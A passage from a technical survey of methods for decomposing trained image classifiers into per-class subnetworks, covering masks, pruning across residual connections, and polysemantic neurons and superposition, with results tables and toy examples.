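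Another solution is to train an output stage. Qi and colleagues keep all N outputs of the cut-down network and add two small fully connected layers, one with N neurons and one with a single neuron. The last neuron's output runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 means yes. For ten classes, this adds only 121 weights and biases. Training on pictures of every class can correct a misplaced cut-off and let the added layers learn how the remaining scores behave together. It can't recover information that only the removed units carried, which is one reason Qi and colleagues train the output stage together with the choice of units. Splitting the network this way requires training, whereas Pan and Rajan's method does not.

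### Accurate or separate

Pan and Rajan tested their method on 16 small networks. They used four collections of pictures, each with ten classes: handwritten digits, the handwritten letters A to J, items of clothing and Japanese characters. For each collection, they trained four networks, with one, two, three and four hidden layers of 49 neurons each. The original networks' accuracy ranged from 76.0% to 98.5%.

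They tried four ways of restoring evidence for the other classes, then added the merging steps to the best one. The table gives averages over the 16 networks. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the weights and biases in two detectors for the same network, which is 0 if the detectors share none and 1 if they are identical.

| Treatment of the other classes | Accuracy of composed classifier | Overlap |
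|---|---|---|
| One picture of each other class per 1,000 of the class itself | 83.6% | 0.56 |
| Equal numbers of pictures, weak connections included | 45.1% | 0.56 |
| Other classes first, then the class itself overwrites them | 22.9% | 0.09 |
| The class itself first, then only strong connections for the others | 89.0% | 0.57 |
| Strong connections, with the other outputs averaged | 88.9% | 0.55 |
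| Strong connections, outputs averaged, irrelevant neurons merged | 89.2% | 0.55 |

A connection counts as strong if it leads to an output that the original network gives a probability above 50%. For a picture of a truck, normally only connections to the truck output qualify. The original networks average 89.3% accuracy. Restoring only the strong connections lowered this by 0.29 points on average, and the final method lowered it by 0.01 points.

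The order of the two passes greatly affects accuracy. Pan and Rajan intended one variant to give the other classes priority, so it processes their pictures first. Processing the pictures of the class itself last then removes or changes the connections that the detector needs to answer no. This variant's average accuracy was only 22.9%, and two of the 16 networks raised that average by reaching 96.3% and 83.8%. The other 14 averaged 13.3%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

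Those two exceptions had overlaps of 0.45 and 0.54, about the same as under the other variants. The other 14 had overlaps of at most 0.14 and accuracies of at most 23.2%. No network had both clearly separate detectors and good accuracy. Some overlap is to be expected in this task, because the cat detector uses evidence for dogs and trucks as evidence against cats, and the dog and truck detectors need that evidence too.

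High overlap does not guarantee accuracy, though. Including weak connections gave almost the same overlap as restoring only strong ones (0.56 against 0.57), but about half the accuracy. The Jaccard index may be too coarse to reflect the difference. The images are 28 by 28 pixels, so a network with one hidden layer has 784 × 49 = 38,416 weights in its first layer and only 490 in its last. The last layer determines how the detector weighs a yes against a no, but it makes up little more than 1% of what the index compares.

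The average loss of 0.01 points depends on one network for letters, the one with four hidden layers, whose accuracy rose from 91.88% to 95.33% without any training. Before the final merging step, its composed classifier had scored 91.89%, almost the same as the original. Without this network, the average loss is 0.24 points. Two of the digit networks lost 1.57 and 2.14 points. Pan and Rajan also chose between the variants by their accuracy on the test pictures, which slightly favours the winner, but the gaps are too wide for this to have changed the choice.

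Even so, a loss of a quarter of a point is small and shows that the repair works on networks of this size. The detectors remain fairly large and similar to one another. In the nine networks that lost no accuracy, an average of 34% of the weights were zero. In 11 of the 16 networks, the average overlap between detectors was above one half.

### Why convolution is harder

This method can't be used on convolutional layers because their weights are shared. In their 2021 paper, Pan and Rajan therefore leave the filters unchanged and keep a list for each layer of the inactive positions, where the detector's output should be zero.

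To build the map for cats, the algorithm runs a first cat picture through the network and lists every position whose value is zero or negative. With each further cat picture, it deletes from the list any position that is active for that picture. One picture is therefore enough to keep a position, whereas under the 2020 rule one picture was enough to remove a neuron. The algorithm then restores the parts that matter for the other classes, using about as many pictures of those classes in total as of cats. With 200 classes and 1,000 cat pictures, that means five pictures from each of the other 199 classes.

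If applied literally, these rules would make the detectors very similar. In CIFAR-10, 1,000 pictures of classes other than cat would include about 111 trucks. A position that is active on only 5% of trucks would have a 99.7% chance of being active on at least one of those 111, which would return it to the cat detector. The positions that stay switched off would mainly be those that are almost never active on any class.

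The output layer is fully connected, so Pan and Rajan reduce it to two outputs by averaging, as before. They then trace backwards through the network to find what else the detector doesn't need. They remove any hidden neuron that contributes only to the "not this class" output, then any neuron in the previous layer that contributes only to the removed ones, and so on. A pooling layer shrinks a grid by summarising small blocks, so with blocks of 2 by 2, one inactive position after pooling corresponds to four before it. Where the network adds the outputs of two layers, the algorithm marks an inactive position in the sum as inactive in both layers.

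Tracing through a convolution lets the algorithm switch off far fewer positions, because the windows overlap. A window two positions wide, sliding along a row of four, gives three outputs. The second position in the row contributes to the first and second outputs, so the algorithm can switch it off only if both are inactive. With 3 by 3 filters moving one step at a time, a position away from the edge contributes to nine positions in every channel of the next layer. If that layer has 16 channels, all 144 values must be inactive before the algorithm can switch the position off.

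Pan and Rajan handle this in two passes. The forward pass numbers the input positions and records which outputs each one feeds, and the backward pass switches off inputs whose outputs are all inactive. Tracing all the way back to the input left the average detector size almost unchanged and increased the average loss from 1.77 to 1.86 points, so they stopped at the last convolutional layer.

### Results on ResNets

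Pan and Rajan tested the convolutional method on ResNets of three depths, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The accuracies below count only the network's first choice. The Jaccard index in the last column compares each detector with the whole network, unlike the index in the 2020 paper. If a detector consists entirely of parts of the network, the index is the share of the network it keeps.

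| Data and network | Original accuracy | Composed accuracy | Loss in points | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 46.3% | 45.6% | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 44.5% | 41.2% | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 45.7% | 44.9% | 0.8 | 0.68 |
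| ImageNet-200, ResNet-20 | 33.2% | 32.6% | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-32 | 31.8% | 31.5% | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-56 | 32.1% | 31.0% | 1.1 | 0.71 |

The average loss is 1.77 points and the average index is 0.63, but these averages combine two quite different groups. In the six networks with an index of 0.63 or more, the loss averaged 0.6 points and never exceeded 1.1. In the three with an index of about one half or less, it averaged 4.1 points. Nine networks are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the pattern from the fully connected networks, where the loss is small as long as each detector keeps most of the original network.

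The ImageNet-200 results before tracing back also support this. The indexes were only 0.43, 0.33 and 0.30, and the losses were 3.6, 10.8 and 2.1 points. After tracing back, the indexes were above 0.7 and the losses had nearly disappeared. Tracing back only removes parts, so it should not make a detector larger, and something else must have changed between the two versions. On the CIFAR networks, tracing back did not change the index and improved accuracy by at most half a point.

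An index of 0.63 doesn't show how different the detectors are. Two detectors that each keep 63% of a network must share at least 26% of it, but they could also be identical. The 2020 figure of 0.55 and the 2021 figure of 0.63 measure different things, although they look comparable.

The original networks were weak, which makes the small losses less impressive. Pan and Rajan trained them without batch normalisation to save time, and the ResNet-56, with 57 convolutional layers, did no better on CIFAR-10 than the ResNet-20, with 21. In *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, Qi, Gao and Sun (2022) reached 90.4% on the same data with a network that had residual connections and only 12 convolutional layers. A poorly trained network may contain many positions that do nothing useful and can be removed without harm.

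The networks may also have been easier to split because they lacked batch normalisation, which tends to leave less class information in single units. Most ResNets in practical use have it, so splitting them could reduce accuracy more than these results suggest.

Splitting also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to build a separate map for every class. Pan and Rajan ran it on a desktop computer without using a graphics card and estimated the emissions from the computer's power consumption. They estimated that splitting a network emitted about 116 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent for CIFAR-10, 371 for CIFAR-100 and 3,800 for ImageNet-200. Each network only has to be split once, and they weigh these emissions against the retraining that the detectors might save later.

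### Removing units for good

None of these detectors is smaller than the network it came from. Qi and colleagues examined Pan and Rajan's published code and models and found that a detector from the 2020 method needs as many arithmetic operations as the original network, and that one from the 2021 method has as many weights. The computer still stores every zero and multiplies by it. A map of inactive positions can't shrink the filters either, because each filter is still used at other positions on the grid.

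Saving memory and time requires deleting whole neurons. In a fully connected network, this means deleting all the weights into and out of each one. *DepGraph* (2023) describes this as removing row k from one layer's weight matrix and column k from the next. The reduction compounds when adjacent layers both shrink. Two layers of 49 neurons have 2,401 weights between them. If each layer loses 20 neurons, 841 weights remain, so keeping 59% of the neurons leaves only 35% of the weights.

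The equivalent in a convolutional layer is to delete a filter, which also removes the channel it produces. Every filter in the next layer has a slice of weights for that channel, which must be deleted too. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of three filters followed by a layer whose filters each have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. If the first layer loses one filter, each filter in the second must shrink to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 weights to fit its input. When they split a network with 13 convolutional layers this way, the detectors had 38% fewer filters on average and needed 48% fewer operations per picture.

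The batch normalisation parameters for each removed channel need cutting as well. One of them is a constant added to the channel's output, so a channel merely set to zero before this step can come out nonzero. Lee and colleagues delete these parameters together with the filter.

Residual connections are the main complication. A ResNet repeatedly adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, channel by channel. If a cat detector keeps 30 channels of the input and 25 of the output, the sizes no longer match and the addition fails. If each side loses one channel, but the input loses channel 5 and the output loses channel 9, the sizes match but the network adds channels that don't correspond. *RL-Pruner* (2024) therefore groups the layers on both sides and removes the same-numbered channels from each.

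These sets can be large, because the output of one addition is an input to the next. *Gator* (2022) traces the dependencies in ResNet-50, which has 53 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and finds 37 groups. Of these, 32 link one layer to the next within a block. Each of the other five links more than two convolutions, some of them along the main path through the network.

Ranking each layer separately can therefore select a set of channels that no working network could have. A cautious solution is to keep every channel selected in any layer of the group, but this removes few channels. If three layers each keep half of their channels, and the selections are independent, the group has to keep 87.5%. With five layers, the figure is 97%. Keeping only the channels selected in every layer would leave just 12.5% in the three-layer case, and each layer would lose most of its selected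 channels.

Ranking the group as a whole usually makes more sense. *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression* (2021) gives all the linked channels one shared mask and scores their combined contribution, so they are kept or removed together. *PruneNet* (2020) also uses a shared mask for layers joined by a skip connection. It mentions that the layers could instead keep different channels and add only those that match. This would slow the network down, however, because standard software adds complete grids much faster.

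Lee and colleagues learn the masks first, then run a final pass that aligns them across skip connections, deletes the unused units and trims the neighbouring layers to fit. Transformers often don't need this pass, because a block can lose units from its internal layers without changing the size of its output. In a convolutional ResNet, however, whether the cat detector can drop a channel depends on every layer in the channel's group, and the channel may matter a great deal for cats in some of those layers.

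## Searching for each class's subnetwork instead of ranking neurons

A ranking scores each unit in the full network and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A search freezes the weights, tries different masks, and keeps the one whose subnetwork recognises cats best with the fewest units. Some searches have produced much smaller detectors than rankings have, with little loss of accuracy. Searching also raises a new doubt, because a powerful enough search can assemble a cat detector from parts the original network did not use to recognise cats.

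### How to train a mask

Let gᵢ be the mask's entry for unit i, which is 1 if the subnetwork keeps the unit and 0 if it does not. The search looks for the mask that minimises

average loss on the training images + λ · (share of units kept).

The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the subnetwork assigns to the correct answer. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on size. If λ is 0.1, removing a tenth of the units reduces the penalty by 0.01, so it improves the overall objective only if the average loss rises by less than 0.01.

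A network with 4,224 filters has 2⁴²²⁴ possible masks for each class, a number with 1,272 digits, so it is impossible to try them all. Gradient descent, the method that trains a network's weights, can handle that many choices, but it works by small adjustments, and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. The usual solution is to give each unit an adjustable number sᵢ, compute the gate gᵢ from it, and multiply the unit's output by the gate.

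The gate can start soft and harden gradually. *Subnetworks and Superposition*, a student project at Brown University by Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan, uses g = 1/(1 + e^(−ts)), which always lies between 0 and 1, and raises t from 1 to 200 during training. This moves the gate from 0.51 to 0.99995 when s = 0.05, and from 0.49 to 0.00005 when s = −0.05.

Qi and colleagues' method, GradSplitter, rounds the gate from the start, setting it to 1 if s is above zero and 0 otherwise. This step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent would never change s. GradSplitter therefore uses the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the rounded gate, while the backward pass ignores the rounding and applies the gate's gradient, limited to between −1 and 1, directly to s.

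Suppose s is 0.01 and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. The size penalty contributes 0.05 to the gradient, and the classification loss contributes −0.02 because the unit helps a little. The total is 0.03, so s falls by 0.003 per step. At the fourth step s drops below zero, to −0.002, and the gate shuts. If the unit matters more in the reduced network, the loss may contribute −0.20 instead. The total is then −0.15, and the next step raises s to 0.013, which reopens the gate.

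The gradient for a gate equals the unit's activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to the gated output. When the gate is open, this is the activation-times-gradient score that some rankings use, computed from the loss instead of the class score. Unlike a ranking, a search recomputes this score after every change to the mask.

### Units that matter only together

Recomputing the score matters when one unit's effect depends on which others are present. For example, suppose a cat detector has four units. Units a and b are duplicates that each output 1 on cats and 0 on everything else, and the next layer caps their sum at 1. Units p and q each output 5 on every picture, but p raises the cat score by 5 and q lowers it by 5. A score above 0.5 counts as a yes.

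| Units removed | Score on cats | Score on other pictures | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| a alone, or b alone | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | Always no |
| p | −4 | −5 | Always no |
| q | 6 | 5 | Always yes |
| p and q | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| b, p and q | 1 | 0 | Correct |

Ablating one unit at a time makes p and q look essential and a and b look useless. Keeping the top two units in that ranking leaves a detector that always outputs "no". The best subnetwork is a or b on its own. Contrast would do better here, since it selects a and b, only one unit more than necessary.

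A search with soft gates can close p and q together without changing the score. It can also lower the gates of a and b until they add up to 1, but it may then stop with both half open, leaving it unclear which unit to keep. Sharpening or rounding the gates forces a choice. Gradient descent still may not find the best mask, because it can stop at a worse one that no small change improves.

Some researchers adapt rankings to deal with this problem. FORCE, one of the scoring methods that Anand and colleagues compare, recomputes each weight's importance as the network shrinks, since removing a weight may have a completely different effect once others are gone. *NeuCEPT* (2022) presents a method for finding neurons critical to a class's predictions and reports that some of them were not among the class's most active neurons.

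### Searching over filters

Qi and colleagues developed two search methods for convolutional networks. The earlier one, CNNSplitter, uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 masks for each class. It selects 50 as parents by quality, swaps sections between pairs of parents, flips each entry with probability 0.1, and repeats this for up to 200 generations. A mask's quality is 0.9 times the accuracy of a composed classifier that includes it, plus 0.1 times the average difference between the detectors in that classifier. Without the second term, keeping every filter would be the easiest way to raise quality.

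The full search space is too large for this method, so CNNSplitter narrows it. It ranks each layer's filters by how active they are on the class, divides the ranked list into 10 or 100 groups, and keeps or removes each group as a whole. Qi and colleagues compared this grouping with random groups and with no groups. They used a plain network with 13 convolutional layers and a residual network with 12, and two data sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house-number digits). The table gives the accuracy of the composed classifiers.

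| Network and data | No groups | Random groups | Groups by activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 86.1% |
| Plain, SVHN | 24.3% | 25.1% | 93.9% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 72.7% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Residual, SVHN | 90.3% | 92.5% | 93.5% |

So ranking by activity can help a search even if it is a poor way to choose the final units. The starting masks mattered too. Some layers still work after losing 90% of their filters and others don't, so CNNSplitter starts with masks that remove fewer filters from the sensitive layers. When Qi and colleagues used random starting masks for the plain CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was only 37.0%, even with filters grouped by activity.

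GradSplitter replaces the genetic algorithm with gradient descent and needs no groups. It gives each class a mask over the filters and a small output stage, and trains all ten pairs together. The loss is the cross-entropy of the composed classifier plus 0.1 times the share of filters kept. The masks start with all filters kept, because removing them all would make every layer output zeros and training would make little progress. For the first five passes through the training data, GradSplitter adjusts only the output stages. It then alternates between five passes that adjust everything and two that adjust only the output stages so they can recover, for 145 passes in total.

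| Network and data | Original accuracy | CNNSplitter accuracy | GradSplitter accuracy | Filters kept by CNNSplitter | Filters kept by GradSplitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 62% | 41% |
| Plain, SVHN | 95.4% | 93.9% | 95.7% | 53% | 35% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 58% | 41% |
| Residual, SVHN | 95.1% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 54% | 30% |

On average, GradSplitter lost 0.58 points and CNNSplitter lost 2.89. The better search may not explain all of this gap, because GradSplitter also trains an output stage that can correct the original network's class scores, while CNNSplitter takes those scores directly from the cut-down network.

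In the plain CIFAR-10 network, GradSplitter kept more filters than CNNSplitter in the first six layers and fewer in the last seven. This makes sense if early layers detect edges and textures that every class needs. Fewer filters don't always make a faster detector, because early layers work on larger grids and each filter there takes more operations. GradSplitter's detectors needed 169 million operations per picture, slightly more than CNNSplitter's 164 million, compared with 314 million for the full network.

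A heavier penalty on size does not always give a smaller detector. On the same network, the detectors kept 54% of the filters at λ = 0.01, 41% at 0.1, 46% at 0.5 and all of them at 1. Qi and colleagues explain that a heavy penalty can remove so many filters in one pass that accuracy collapses. GradSplitter selects among the versions from different passes mainly by accuracy, so at λ = 1 it selected one that still had every filter.

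The search takes a lot of computation. It runs each picture through ten masked copies of the network, so its 145 passes through the data require about seven times as many network runs as the 200 passes that trained the original. This is worthwhile only if people reuse the detectors often.

### Masks over single weights

Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, search over individual weights, which allows much finer cuts. They fix the subnetwork's size in advance instead of penalising it. Each weight has a score, and the forward pass uses only the weights with the top k% of scores, with k = 10 in the main experiments. Gradient descent changes the scores but not the weights. At the end, a small trained layer called a grafting layer converts the ten class scores into a yes-or-no answer.

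They tested this on networks with the same four designs that Pan and Rajan used. For handwritten digits, the composed classifiers averaged 96.4% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for the final version of Pan and Rajan's method. For clothing, the averages were 85.7% and 87.1%, respectively. The detectors contained a tenth of the weights, whereas Pan and Rajan's kept about two thirds in the networks where they lost no accuracy.

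Kingetsu and colleagues also tested each detector alone, which shows things that a composed classifier's accuracy can't. Half the images in each digit's test showed that digit, and half showed the other nine. In the network with one hidden layer, the ten detectors averaged 96.8% on their own digits' tests, so they can reject other digits. The researchers then tested each detector on the wrong digit's test, such as the 0 detector on the test for 1. A perfect 0 detector would wrongly reject every 1 and wrongly accept every 0. Zeros make up a ninth of the other half, so it would score 8/9 of 50%, or 44.4%. The actual scores ranged from 43.7% to 46.6%.

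Kingetsu and colleagues want detectors to share weights, whereas most work on splitting aims for detectors that share little. They merge detectors for reuse, and the merged network is smaller if its detectors use the same weights. They therefore add a penalty that pulls each detector's scores towards the average over all detectors. For two digits, the penalty reduced the merged detectors from 17.5% of the network's weights to 12.2%.

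Each detector has 10% of the weights, so these figures imply that two detectors share 2.5% of the network's weights without the penalty and 7.8% with it, or Jaccard indexes of about 0.14 and 0.64. Two random selections would share 1%. One trained network can therefore yield detectors that are nearly separate or mostly the same, depending on what the search rewards. This makes low overlap between learned masks weak evidence that the network itself separates its classes. The penalty did little harm on digits, but its strongest setting reduced accuracy in larger networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

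### Tracing a class's route, and mutating neurons

Two other methods look for the class's subnetwork without training a mask. In *CNN LEGO*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2022) trace how evidence for each class travels through the network. They compute the gradient of the class probability with respect to every position in a channel's grid, discard the negative values and add up the rest. A channel with a high total counts as critical for the class. They keep the filter that produces each critical channel and the slices of the next layer's filters that take it as input, connecting the critical channels from layer to layer.

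In the late layers of VGG-16, a common convolutional network, a few filters per class had high totals and most had low ones. But the least certain pictures dominate these totals, even though Hu and colleagues used only pictures with a confidence above 0.9 for this analysis. This is because the probability p changes with the class score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999.

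Discarding negative gradients also discards evidence against the class. A unit like n4 in the earlier example, which is active on trucks and lowers the cat score, would drop out of the cat route. The results suggest that losing this evidence matters. The table shows accuracy when Hu and colleagues kept the routes for several classes and removed the rest.

| Classes kept | Network | Original | After cutting | After one pass of retraining |
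|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 94.1% | 79.4% | 97.0% |
| 3 from CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 42.3% | 93.8% |
| 10 from CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 78.5% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| 10 from CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 51.8% | 88.1% |
| 40 from CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 77.6% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| 40 from CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 73.7% | 79.5% |

The cut ResNet-50 with three classes is not far above the 33% accuracy that guessing would give, even though choosing among fewer classes should be easier. Retraining restores the accuracy, but it also changes the weights, so it doesn't show that the traced route was sufficient. For single classes, Hu and colleagues report mostly 100% accuracy, which would be trivial to reach if the test pictures all came from that class.

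INCITE, which Ali Ghanbari presented in 2024, borrows from mutation testing, in which programmers make small deliberate changes to a program and check whether its tests detect them. According to Reynolds and Ghanbari's *Mutation-based Modular Decomposition of Deep Neural Networks*, INCITE changes individual neurons and measures the effect on the network's outputs. The resulting contribution scores guide the split. This is closer to ablation than to a joint search, and it has the same difficulty with duplicates such as a and b.

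The scores can be very uneven. In one layer Reynolds and Ghanbari describe, five neurons scored 3410, 1238, 809, 303 and 248, so the first scored more than the other four together. They wanted INCITE to keep the top cluster of neurons instead of a fixed number, but did not get this to work. They describe INCITE's loss of accuracy as minimal without giving figures. Ngo and colleagues later compared INCITE and GradSplitter with their own training method. Testing every neuron separately is also slow, and *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) tries to speed this up by grouping neurons and mutations.

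### Circuits for a thousand ImageNet classes

Most of these experiments used ten classes. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle extracted a subnetwork from AlexNet for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They wanted to know whether recognising a category requires the whole network or only a partly separate circuit, a question neuroscientists also ask about the brain.

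Their method combines a ranking with a search for the cut-off:

1. For each class, they give every weight an activation-times-gradient score for the signal that passes through it, averaged over pictures. Four pictures per class were enough for a stable order.
2. They set the lowest-scoring weights in the fully connected layers to zero, a few more each time. At each size they fit one number, a constant added to the class score, because pruning can shift the whole score up or down.
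3. They stop when accuracy on 20 pictures per class falls below a threshold, then do the same in the convolutional layers.

Accuracy here is the share of the class's pictures that the network labels correctly, minus the share of other pictures that it wrongly assigns to the class. On 30 new pictures per class, the circuits averaged 47.5%, which is 90.9% of the unpruned network's 52.3%. Their average *sparsity* was 45.3%. Andrade and Konkle don't define the word, but they prune by sweeping over increasing sparsities, so it must mean the share of weights set to zero, and the average circuit keeps 54.7% of the weights. Anand and colleagues apparently use the word for the share kept, so their "3%-7% sparsity" describes far smaller subnetworks. However, those subnetworks explain a single channel's response to one kind of picture, not a class score.

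The accuracy and sparsity figures depend on each other, because the stopping rule largely determines the accuracy and a stricter threshold would have left larger circuits. Sparsity varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Most pairs of circuits used very similar sets of weights, but some classes' circuits overlapped much less with the others.

In the test, Andrade and Konkle replace one class score with the circuit's score and take the other 999 from the full network, so these circuits are not complete single-class detectors. A goldfish circuit doesn't have to include the weights that detect sharks, because the full network supplies the shark score. A detector that has to reject other classes on its own would probably need more than 54.7% of the weights, or a trained output stage.

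### Finding a detector or making one

Training a mask is a form of training, even though no weights change. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) and *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), on which Kingetsu and colleagues build, trained masks over networks with random weights and obtained subnetworks that classified images accurately. The random networks had learned nothing about the classes, so training the masks must have created this ability.

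Choosing which weights to keep can have nearly the same effect as adjusting them. Suppose, for example, that the same signal reaches a neuron through four connections with the random weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.7. Keeping some of them and removing the others gives total weights from −1.1 to 1.2, and every value in that range is within 0.15 of an achievable total. With more connections, the gaps between achievable totals become smaller.

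The objection is more serious when the search has more freedom. Andrade and Konkle fit two cut-offs and one constant per class, so their search has little freedom to create a detector that the network didn't already contain. GradSplitter sets 4,224 gates per class in the plain network and also trains a small output stage. Kingetsu and colleagues choose among 38,906 weights in their smallest network, more than nine times GradSplitter's number of gates, even though that network is tiny.

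The most direct control is to repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same pictures, loss, size limit and output stage. If both searches gave detectors that are 96% accurate, the original result would not be evidence of anything the network learned in training. If the random copy reached only 60%, most of the difference would come from the trained weights. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would be a stricter control, because it keeps their values and changes only their arrangement.

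Kingetsu and colleagues cite the random-network results as a reason to expect their method to work, but they don't test what the same search would achieve on random weights. Andrade and Konkle, who need this comparison least, don't run it either, and neither do Anand and colleagues. Qi and colleagues' five research questions cover accuracy, repair, reuse and speed, but not this comparison. The size of the effect in single-class detectors is therefore an open question.

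A second useful control is to keep the trained weights, pick units at random, and train only the output stage. Shu's ConvNeXt experiment was similar, and a random 2% of the channels did about as well as the most active ones. So high accuracy after training an output stage doesn't show that the search picked special units.

Whether the search found the detector in the network or created it matters a great deal for understanding the network, and for any repair that assumes the detector behaves like the part it came from, though not for someone who only wants a small, accurate digit detector. One way to check, without needing a random network, is to compare the detector with the original on pictures the search never used. Anand and colleagues found that their learned masks sometimes changed a channel's responses to such pictures considerably, and Lee and colleagues found that the detector and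 the original often gave different answers near the borders between classes.

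## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Most of the methods so far keep or remove whole neurons, which causes trouble when one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and calls neurons of this kind *polysemantic*. Artificial images designed to activate this neuron as strongly as possible contain cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it does not respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

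Another InceptionV1 neuron seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). But a neuron with varied triggers isn't always polysemantic, because the triggers may be related. For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways, then combines them in neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends on what people consider related. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a network's concepts need not have a natural human description, so two things that look unrelated to people may still have something in common.

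### More features than neurons

A *feature* is a property of the picture that the network represents, such as a car front. The network can represent a feature as a *direction*, a fixed pattern of activation across a layer's neurons, instead of with a dedicated neuron. A layer can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, which Olah and colleagues call *superposition*.

Suppose two neurons, u and v, represent three features. A cat face activates u, a dog face activates v, and a car front activates both. The next layer computes three scores, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

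| Picture | u | v | Cat: u − v | Dog: v − u | Car: u + v − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores are correct for any picture that shows only one of the three objects (a cat, a dog or a car). A picture of a cat with a dog gives the next layer the same input as a picture of a car. If cats and dogs appear independently of each other, this error affects one picture in 10,000 when each appears in 1% of pictures, and one in four when each appears in half.

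Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained very small networks on artificial data to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W compresses the list, and its transpose Wᵀ expands it. When five features were nearly always present and the network had two numbers to store them in, it stored only the two most important. When features were rare, networks of this kind stored more features than they had dimensions, in directions that were not all perpendicular. Each active feature then slightly activates others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. A negative bias b followed by the ReLU removes small amounts of interference. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

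Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results extend to real networks. *Zoom In* describes one suggestive case in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, which suggests that mixing saves neurons.

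Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, and the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats the two as separate phenomena. A network with two features and two neurons could give each feature its own neuron, but it may still use a neuron that responds to both, as in the next example.

### How a mixed neuron breaks a cat detector

Let unit h output 1 for a cat face or a car front, and let unit g output 1 for car fronts only. The cat score is h − g.

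| Picture | h | g | Full network: h − g | Detector with h only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car front | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On cat pictures, the mean activation is 1 for h and 0 for g. A ranking by activity therefore keeps h and drops g, and the car's score rises from 0 to 1. Cats and cars now have the same score, so raising the cut-off can't separate them. Training an output stage on h can't either, since h has the same value for both.

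Giving each detector its own copy of h leaves both meanings in both copies, because each copy has the same incoming weights as the original and responds to the same pictures. A car still scores 1 on the cat detector. If the car score is g, the car also scores 1 on the car detector, and the composed classifier has to break a tie. Copying does allow someone to edit one detector without changing the other.

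Keeping g in the cat detector solves the problem, and a ranking that counts evidence against a class would keep it. Contrast times weight, for example, gives both h and g a score of 0.5 when there are equal numbers of cats, cars and other pictures. But g cancels only one of h's other meanings. If h also responded to cauliflower, the detector would need a cauliflower unit too, and that unit might have further meanings of its own. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. A cat detector that includes every necessary correction could end up containing most of the network.

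### How common mixed neurons are

Estimates of how many neurons respond to several unrelated things range from a few hundred in a layer of 2,048 to about 85% of a sample, depending on which activations researchers examine and how they judge them.

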